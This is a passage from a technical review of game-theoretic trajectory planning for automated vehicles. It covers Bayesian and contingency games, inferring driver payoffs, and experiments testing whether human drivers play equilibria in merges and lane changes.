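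Peters and colleagues simplify the game enough to solve it by assuming that the possible intentions form a finite list, that the other person knows their own intention and acts rationally on it, and that all uncertainty disappears at the branching time. The planner also needs an estimate of that time. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) explains that a planner that runs repeatedly also has to re-estimate its beliefs from the predicted trajectories.

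A merging vehicle might learn the intention of the driver ahead of a gap before it learns that of the driver behind. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows several branching times. If each of the other drivers has two possible intentions, two drivers produce four scenarios and five produce 32, so the solver works on the scenarios in parallel and gradually brings their shared parts into agreement.

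In 100 randomised collision-avoidance encounters between three agents, using several branching times raised the success rate from 66% to 94% and cut the average solving time from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per planning step. That is still slow for a freeway, where a car at 20 m/s covers about 9 metres in 0.46 seconds.

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, solve a Bayesian game instead. They treat each type of each driver as a separate player, so a driver who may be fast or slow becomes two players who never interact. If the proximity cost is the same for both players in a pair, this larger game has a potential function, and the planner only has to minimise that one function. This function is the sum of each player's own driving cost, weighted by the probability of that type, and each pair's proximity cost, weighted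 by the probability that the two types occur together.

Huang and colleagues' solver took 0.07 seconds for a merge with three such players and 0.23 seconds with 13. iLQGames took 137 seconds with three and more than ten minutes with seven. They also show that contingency games have a potential function. They solved one with ten possible intentions in 0.06 seconds, compared with 22.8 seconds for the original method.

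In one merging scenario, the automated car is the target-lane vehicle. Its desired speed is 3 m/s, and it believes the merging vehicle's desired speed is either about 3.5 or about 2.5 m/s. If it gives the faster speed a 90% probability, it slows and lets the other vehicle merge ahead. If it gives the slower speed a 90% probability, it speeds up and the other vehicle merges behind. If it considers both equally likely, it holds its speed.

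Huang and colleagues compared this planner with one that treats the most likely intention as certain, testing both with fixed beliefs and with beliefs updated in each planning cycle. They ran 500 merges, with five draws of the other vehicle's intention for each of 100 random starting states.

| Planner | Beliefs | Average closest distance (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average departure from desired speed (m/s) | Average departure from reference path (m) |
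|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest intention | Fixed | 2.12 | 0.343 | 0.486 | 3.20 |
| Likeliest intention | Updated | 2.20 | 0.327 | 0.472 | 3.26 |
| Bayesian | Fixed | 2.35 | 0.291 | 0.458 | 3.31 |
| Bayesian | Updated | 2.32 | 0.280 | 0.418 | 3.30 |

With fixed beliefs, the Bayesian planner kept 11% more distance and accelerated or braked 15% less, though it strayed slightly further from its reference path. In one example with odds of 51 to 49, the planner that planned only for the most likely intention sped up, then had to brake hard when the other driver did the opposite. Updating its beliefs made the Bayesian planner smoother but did not increase its distance from the other vehicle.

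These tests measure how well one car drives, not how often policies reach an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues let the other vehicles know everyone's intentions and follow a Nash equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, so the planner and the other vehicles were solving different games. They also drew the true intentions from the distribution that the planner assumed, which is the most favourable case for it. On small robots, the planner took about 0.05 seconds per plan. They say that it does not yet allow for limited rationality or sensor noise.

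### Inferring payoffs from observed motion

All these planners start from a list of types with known payoffs. Inverse game methods instead infer the payoffs that best explain how people moved, assuming they were playing an equilibrium.

Observed play may reveal very little about a driver's payoffs. If the target-lane driver yields in all of 100 merges at a pure equilibrium, this shows only that the driver prefers yielding, worth 1, to a conflict, so penalties of 10 and 1,000 fit equally well. Observations are more informative at a mixed equilibrium, where each driver's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. For example, if the merging driver goes in 3 out of 14 encounters, this implies that the *target-lane* driver's penalty is 10.

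Khakpour and colleagues fitted ten parameters per vehicle to recorded driving at four intersections in Washington, D.C. The recordings did not determine how heavily drivers weigh predicted conflicts or steering effort. The fitted game could therefore reproduce the recorded trajectories and still be unreliable in tighter conflicts, where the conflict weight largely determines whether the vehicles collide. Khakpour and colleagues set the two weights from safety and comfort targets instead.

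Methods also differ in whether they output one best estimate of the payoffs or a range. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) explain in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* that maximum-likelihood methods find the single set of payoffs that makes the observations most probable, which can lead to unsafe actions if the estimate is wrong. Bayesian methods keep a probability for every candidate set, but they are often too slow to use in real time.

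Sun and colleagues fit a game with mixed strategies, treating each observed trajectory as one draw from a distribution rather than an exact best response. They train one neural network to generate plausible trajectories and another to represent the penalty for being near another agent. Training takes under 20 minutes and uses fewer than 100 demonstrations. In simulations where a robot and four other agents crossed at a single point, the robot's actions were about as safe and efficient as those computed from the true game. They did not test the method on driving.

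*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) comes closer to the two-action merge, since its players choose between going and waiting. The experiments test whether several methods can recover known payoff weights from simulated play drawn from a correlated equilibrium. A second test uses an uncontrolled intersection in a traffic simulator.

*GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) avoids estimating payoffs. It observes each vehicle for five seconds and scores the driver's aggressiveness from behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. An auction then lets the most aggressive driver go first. In the two-action merge, this amounts to a rule for choosing between the pure equilibria. Chandra and Manocha prove that no driver gains by misstating a bid. But the bid comes from observed driving, so a driver could still get priority by driving more aggressively during those five seconds. Every vehicle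 also has to accept the order the auction produces.

### When the real driver is not on the list

Bayes' rule can only distribute probability among the driver types that a planner considers. If the real driver matches none of them, the planner may assign more and more probability to a wrong type.

In the earlier example with a conflict penalty of 100, after three half seconds without the gap closing, the planner puts the probability that the other driver is pushy at 2% and goes, expecting an average payoff of about 0.7. But if the driver is looking at a phone, they left the gap open because they never noticed the merging vehicle, and there is a 50% chance that they will not notice it now. The average payoff from going is then −48.5. More observations of the same kind would have made the planner even more certain that the driver would yield.

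Theory gives little assurance that a driving policy will reach a Nash equilibrium with a driver whose payoffs or reasoning are unknown. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who keep updating their beliefs come to predict one another accurately and approach a Nash equilibrium. As *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* explains, the result requires the players' beliefs to give a positive probability to everything that can happen. A policy can violate this condition if its beliefs leave out the other driver's real type. The theorem is also about play over a long period, whereas a merge lasts seconds. Even players who learn can reach a "subjective" equilibrium if their starting beliefs differ, and this need not be a Nash equilibrium.

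Assuming the wrong type of driver is sometimes harmless. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) proves that a planner keeps a form of optimality if the assumed behaviour has consequences close enough to those of the real behaviour, and gives a condition designers can check. For example, mistaking an absent-minded driver for a polite one does not matter if both would leave the gap open.

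Models that allow for mistakes, such as those of Li and colleagues and Dai and colleagues, give every action at least a small probability. The planner can therefore account for any unexpected move, but it may treat the move as noise when the other driver is actually of a type it doesn't list. Li and colleagues' 99% safety requirement has the same weakness, because the planner calculates the probability of safety from its own driver models.

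A designer could reserve some probability for an unlisted type of driver who keeps speed half the time. This makes the merging vehicle more cautious. With a conflict penalty of 10, a reserve above about 43% is enough by itself to stop the vehicle from going. With a penalty of 100, a reserve of 6% is enough, and the vehicle then waits even for drivers who are almost certain to yield.

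## Whether human drivers play the equilibrium

The equilibrium an automated car computes is a good forecast of a human driver only if people drive roughly as it predicts. To study whether they do, some researchers put people into a traffic game and record their choices, while others take recorded driving and search for payoffs that make a game reproduce it.

### Two people in one simulated merge

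In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had pairs of people drive in the same simulated merge. This let them control the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, which are left to chance in recordings of real traffic. Nine pairs took part, each person watching from above on a separate screen. Two lanes met at a single point. The cars first passed through a 50-metre tunnel, where the drivers could see both cars but not control them. The drivers then had 50 metres to accelerate or brake before the lanes joined. Nobody could steer, and neither car had the right of way.

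The researchers asked the drivers to keep their initial speed of about 10 m/s and to avoid a collision. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from that speed, and both drivers had to wait 20 seconds after a crash. All 11 starting conditions put the cars on a collision course, and each pair drove every condition ten times. Of the 990 merges, 28 ended in a collision.

The starting conditions largely determined who went first. Siebinga and colleagues describe them by the difference in speed and the projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. In five of the ten unequal conditions, the same car went first in every merge without a crash, whichever pair was driving. The same was true in a sixth condition, with one exception. When there was no difference in headway or speed, the two sides went first almost equally often.

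In the fitted regression, the left driver goes first in about 99% of merges when the projected headway is 4 metres and the speeds are equal. At the same headway, if the left car is 0.8 m/s faster, this falls to about 82%. The extra speed is a disadvantage because a faster car with the same projected headway leaves the tunnel farther back.

In most merges without a collision, one driver began by accelerating and the other by slowing down, so their expectations about who would go first were compatible before either could react to the other. Drivers who shared a rule for choosing between two pure equilibria would behave this way. At the mixed equilibrium of the earlier payoff table, one driver proceeds and the other gives way in only about a third of encounters. However, each pair met 110 times, so partners may have learned each other's habits.

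The payoffs also differed from those in the table. The instructions rewarded keeping a steady speed, so each driver had reason to let the other adjust, and in some pairs one driver did nearly all the adjusting. When two drivers had to open a 10-metre gap between them, every way of dividing the 10 metres was an equilibrium, including one driver opening nearly all of it.

The drivers' pedal use fits game-based models less well. They held the accelerator or brake at one level for a while and then changed it abruptly, so their speeds plotted over time form triangles. Many planners assume that drivers minimise the squared departure from a desired speed, which would produce smooth curves instead. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers settle on a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working, rather than continuously optimising.

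This is good evidence that a trajectory solver does not literally describe how people use the pedals. It is weaker evidence about equilibrium, because a driver with a crude plan might gain very little by switching to a better one. Measuring that gain would require the drivers' own payoffs, which the experiment did not establish. The view from above helps drivers judge speeds, so the merge may also have been easier than a real one.

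### A merging model without an equilibrium

The same researchers then built a model in which drivers don't calculate a best response. Each simulated driver in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) has a plan, a belief and a tolerance for risk.

The plan is a constant acceleration, chosen for comfort and closeness to the desired speed over the next six seconds, with no penalty for a crash. The belief is a probability distribution over the other car's future positions, based on how that car has moved in the past four seconds, and it is wider when the movement has been erratic. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap.

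If the risk rises above the driver's upper threshold, the driver looks for a new constant acceleration that lowers it. If the risk stays below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver treats the conflict as settled and returns to the preferred speed. The model therefore produces blocks of steady pedal input, as the human drivers do. Each driver's thresholds also shift slightly with the cars' relative position and speed, which can give one driver more reason to act.

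Siebinga and colleagues fitted the thresholds to how much each participant's speed changed in the first second after the tunnel, then simulated all 990 merges. The modelled drivers crashed 29 times and the humans 28. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the model and 4.5 metres for the humans. The model also reproduced the effect of headway on who went first, but speed differences mattered less in the model than they did for people.

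Differences in risk tolerance explain why one driver in a pair adjusted more than the other. In the third pair, the left driver, whose upper threshold was 0.49, did most of the adjusting, while the right driver, whose threshold was 0.63, barely reacted. The model predicted gaps for particular pairs less well. In one condition, a modelled driver stopped completely in two of ten runs, which no human did.

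The results do more than reproduce the fitted data, because the researchers took the thresholds from the first second alone, and the merging order and gaps emerged later. But they also set ten other parameters by hand, some of them to match the same 18 people. The results show that an equilibrium is not needed to reproduce these merges, but a Nash model might still do better, since the researchers did not fit one to the same merges.

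### A narrow road with known payoffs

In *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem*, Shapira and Azaria (2021) had people play a game with explicit payoffs. Two players start at opposite ends of a road with room for one car, drawn as a grid six squares long, and try to get past each other rather than merge. Both move at the same time, and each can advance, stay put or step down into a lower row to let the other pass. A player earns 30 points for reaching the far end and loses 1 point per time step, and each player loses 100 points in a collision.

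In one equilibrium, the first player always advances and the second moves aside when the two get close. In another, the roles are swapped. Each of 446 people played once against one of several computer-controlled players, and only a small portion followed either equilibrium strategy.

Equilibrium mismatch is part of the difficulty, because a person who plays a stranger once cannot know which of the two equilibria the stranger follows. People who faced the program that always advances averaged −18.4 points, which implies a collision in roughly a third of games. Stepping aside would have earned them more than 20 points. Against the careful program, people averaged −0.9 points, which implies a collision in about a fifth of games.

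Shapira and Azaria prove that the two strategies form an equilibrium, but not that the game has no others. Some participants also faced a program that moved at random, and neither strategy is necessarily a best response to it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people do not reach these two equilibria unaided than that they respond badly to what they see.

Shapira and Azaria also used the recorded behaviour to estimate how often people took each action in each position, then computed the program's best response. This program was predicted to earn 14.5 points per game but lost 5.3, so the model of how people behaved with one set of partners did not predict well how they behaved with a new one. A version that gave 87% of the weight to the human's score and 13% to its own earned 15.9 points per game, and its human partners earned 17.1.

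### Equilibrium with mistakes

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium in 1995 as a way to allow for error. Each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, and has a correct idea of how often the other player chooses each action. For the two-action merge, the usual form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(U_go − U_wait)))

where p is the probability that the merging driver goes, and U_go and U_wait are that driver's average payoffs given how often the target-lane driver keeps speed. The target-lane driver's probability follows the same formula. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly payoffs affect choices. At λ = 0 both drivers toss a coin, and as λ grows, the solutions approach Nash equilibria.

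With the payoffs in the earlier table and λ = 0.1, the only solution has each driver proceeding 43% of the time. At λ = 1 there are three solutions. In one, each driver proceeds 28% of the time, so they conflict in about 8% of encounters, compared with 4.6% at the mixed Nash equilibrium. In the other two, one driver proceeds 95% of the time and the other almost never does. A model that allows for mistakes can therefore still leave open which driver goes first.

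To fit such a model, researchers look for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. This takes repeated calculation, because each driver's probabilities depend on the other's. Arbis and Dixit start with guesses for the probabilities of merging and giving way and estimate the payoff weights that best explain the choices. They then use those weights to recalculate the probabilities, and repeat both steps until the values stop changing.

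The data are 397 encounters on a California on-ramp. A target-lane driver counts as giving way if the car is decelerating at 0.25 m/s² or more. For a merge without cooperation, the merging driver's payoff depends on the square of the car's speed, a proxy for the energy of a crash.

Recorded choices cannot determine λ separately from the scale of the payoffs, because doubling λ and halving every payoff leaves each probability in the formula unchanged. A fitted λ therefore measures rationality only if something else fixes that scale. Arbis and Dixit avoid the problem by leaving λ out of their formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

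### 7,636 lane changes in Waymo's data

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) fits a quantal response equilibrium to 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's automated vehicles in US cities. A Waymo vehicle changed lanes in 533 of them and was the target-lane vehicle in 1,706. In the other 5,397, both drivers were human.

Chung and colleagues first sorted the drivers with k-means clustering, which groups cases with similar measurements. One group of lane changers moved over faster, at a sharper angle, and gained speed. They call this group defective and the gentler one cooperative. Among target-lane drivers, the cooperative group braked harder and lost an average of 5 m/s.

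| Role | Waymo vehicles labelled cooperative | Human drivers labelled cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changer | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| Target-lane driver | 33.1% | 26.1% |

These labels describe driving style, and drivers may have different reasons for the same style. A target-lane driver who brakes for a queue ahead could be classed as cooperative without having noticed the lane changer.

Chung and colleagues estimated each driver's payoffs from 11 measurements taken before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps. They set the payoff to zero when both drivers defect and modeled the other payoffs as weighted sums of the measurements. The model has 216 payoff coefficients and six values of λ, one for each combination of role and vehicle-type pairing.

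On lane changes not used to fit it, the model predicted 1,342 cooperative lane changers out of 2,291, and the actual number was 1,347. It was much less accurate about individual encounters. Judging by its success rates for the four possible outcomes, it predicted both drivers' behaviour correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common outcome.

Chung and colleagues then asked how often the fitted payoffs formed a social dilemma, a game in which both drivers do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but temptation, fear or both give a driver a reason to defect. A driver's payoff is R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The three kinds of dilemma rank these payoffs differently. The last two columns count the encounters in which one driver's payoffs fit each game.

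| Game | Ranking | Driver's best response | Lane changer | Target-lane driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect whatever the other does | 85 | 381 |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | Do the same as the other | 180 | 413 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Do the opposite of the other | 4 | 54 |
| No dilemma | Any other | Varies | 7,367 | 6,788 |

The lane changer faced a dilemma in about 4% of encounters and the target-lane driver in about 11%. Both drivers faced one in only 33 encounters. If both face the same type of dilemma, a Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both defect. A Stag Hunt has two pure equilibria, in which the drivers act alike, and Chicken has two pure equilibria, in which they act differently.

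The near absence of Chicken does not contradict the payoff table used in earlier sections, because that table would not count as Chicken here, even though its drivers also do best by acting differently. If giving way is cooperation, the table's payoffs are T = 3, S = 1, R = 0 and P = −10. S is higher than R because giving way while the other driver proceeds is better than both giving way, so the table would fall in the "no dilemma" row. The 7,367 encounters in that row could therefore include many with two opposite equilibria.

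The data also cover a different decision, in which defecting means changing lanes abruptly or declining to brake for someone who does. Every recorded lane change was completed, so the data leave out drivers who waited or gave up. Chung and colleagues say that including failed attempts would give a fuller picture.

A more basic problem is that the classification requires some information that can't be inferred from drivers' choices. A driver's choice depends on how much they prefer one of their own actions to the other, given what the other driver does, and not on how much they like the other driver's cooperation. In Chung and colleagues' equations, R and T affect the choice only through their difference.

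Suppose a driver has T = 5.5, R = 4.5, P = 0 and S = −1, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Subtracting 5 from both T and R gives T = 0.5 and R = −0.5. Mutual cooperation is then worse than mutual defection, so there is no dilemma, but the driver behaves identically in both games. Chung and colleagues penalise large coefficients, which narrows the possible levels of R and T but does not determine them. The shares of 4% and 11% therefore depend partly on which of several equally good solutions the fitting program returned.

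The same penalty undermines their comparison of rationality. The fitted λ is 1.82 for Waymo vehicles changing lanes in front of humans and 1.23 for humans doing the same. They interpret the difference as more consistent choices by the automated vehicles. However, the penalty applies to the payoff coefficients and not to λ, so raising λ and shrinking the coefficients in proportion would always improve the fit, up to the limit of 10 that the researchers set for λ. All six reported values are below 2.4, so they probably reflect where the search stopped.

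Finally, Chung and colleagues simulated vehicles that play these games repeatedly and copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Cooperation rose overall in every scenario. Copying depends on payoff levels, so the uncertainty about R and T also affects this result. The recordings contain no encounters between two automated vehicles, so the payoffs for those encounters are assumed. Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a method because the Waymo data have known inaccuracies.

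### Learning payoffs from cut-ins

In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) fitted a related model to cut-ins on German highways. A cut-in is a lane change into a tight gap that forces the driver behind to react. Song used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much weight drivers give to factors such as safety, comfort and speed. Like inverse game methods, it infers payoffs from behaviour.

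Song selected situations in which a driver had a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds in the next lane and a noticeable speed difference from the vehicle in that lane. Drivers cut in within three seconds in about 21.5% of cases and stayed in their lane in the rest. Precision in the table is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision for cut-ins | Recall for cut-ins |
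|---|---|---|---|
| Basic features | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| More detailed features | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Features of the last half second added | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Learned features plus a car-following simulation | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |
| Earlier model with preset payoff formulas | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |

Predicting that nobody ever cuts in would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of these models. Song accepted lower accuracy to catch more of the rarer cut-ins, which matter more for safety. Adding the recent past about doubled recall of cut-ins, from 24% to 49%.

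The comparison with the earlier model is doubtful. That model detected 39% of cut-ins and wrongly flagged about 26% of the cases where drivers stayed. If 21.5% of the test cases were cut-ins, its precision would be about 29%, not 4.4%.

However accurate the models are, the results provide little evidence about whether drivers play the equilibrium. In the first three models, the payoff from cutting in is the same whether the target-lane driver yields or holds speed. The predicted reply therefore doesn't affect the lane changer's choice, and the models can predict cut-ins even if drivers don't respond to each other.

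### Whether a good fit shows equilibrium play

When researchers choose the payoffs to match the behaviour, even drivers who ignore each other can appear to be at equilibrium. Suppose both drivers in the two-action merge toss a coin. With a conflict penalty of 10, either could gain 2 by always giving way. A researcher who does not know the penalty can estimate it from the mixed equilibrium, where each driver proceeds with probability 3/(4 + C). Setting this to one half gives C = 2. The fitted payoffs match the behaviour exactly and make both best-response gaps zero, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the drivers care little about a conflict.

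A stronger test is to fix the payoffs first, then change the situation and see whether drivers respond as the equilibrium predicts. In the earlier example of a ramp running out, the mixed equilibrium predicts that the merging driver's behaviour stays the same and the target-lane driver becomes less likely to yield. Drivers who chose by tossing a coin would not change their behaviour, so the fitted game would fail the test.

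Khakpour and colleagues used recordings from urban intersections to compare the Nash game with two other models that have the same cost terms. One is the independent planner, which relies on fixed forecasts of the other vehicles. The other is a cooperative model in which all vehicles minimise their total cost. The researchers fitted each model separately to the same 819 vehicles, then predicted each vehicle's trajectory from its starting state and route, using average parameters from other drivers. The table gives the average position error in metres.

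| Version | Fit to recorded trajectories | Prediction, vehicle near another | Prediction, vehicle on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.00 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 1.03 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 1.05 | 8.04 | 7.31 |

The versions fit the data almost equally well, so fit alone could not have identified the equilibrium version. In prediction, the Nash version's error is about 0.4 to 0.5 metres lower for vehicles with another vehicle nearby, and its advantage is much smaller for the rest. This pattern is expected if drivers anticipate one another while pursuing their own aims, and it is better evidence of strategic driving than any of the fits to lane changes. The improvement is still only about 5 or 6%. In a separate test, where the models were also given each vehicle's final position, the cooperative version had the lower average error, 4.09 metres against 4.33, but the difference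 was not statistically significant.

The fits also suggest that drivers respond late. Khakpour and colleagues let each driver react to where the others had been a moment earlier, and the median delay among interacting vehicles was 1.3 seconds. Including the delay reduced the fitting error for those vehicles from 0.93 to 0.88 metres. It did not improve predictions for drivers the model had not been fitted to, so they set the delay to zero for prediction. They use the Nash equilibrium to compute how a conflict resolves, "not as a claim that drivers solve games". Their recorded vehicles rarely came close to one another, so the size of the Nash version's advantage in a contested merge is unknown.
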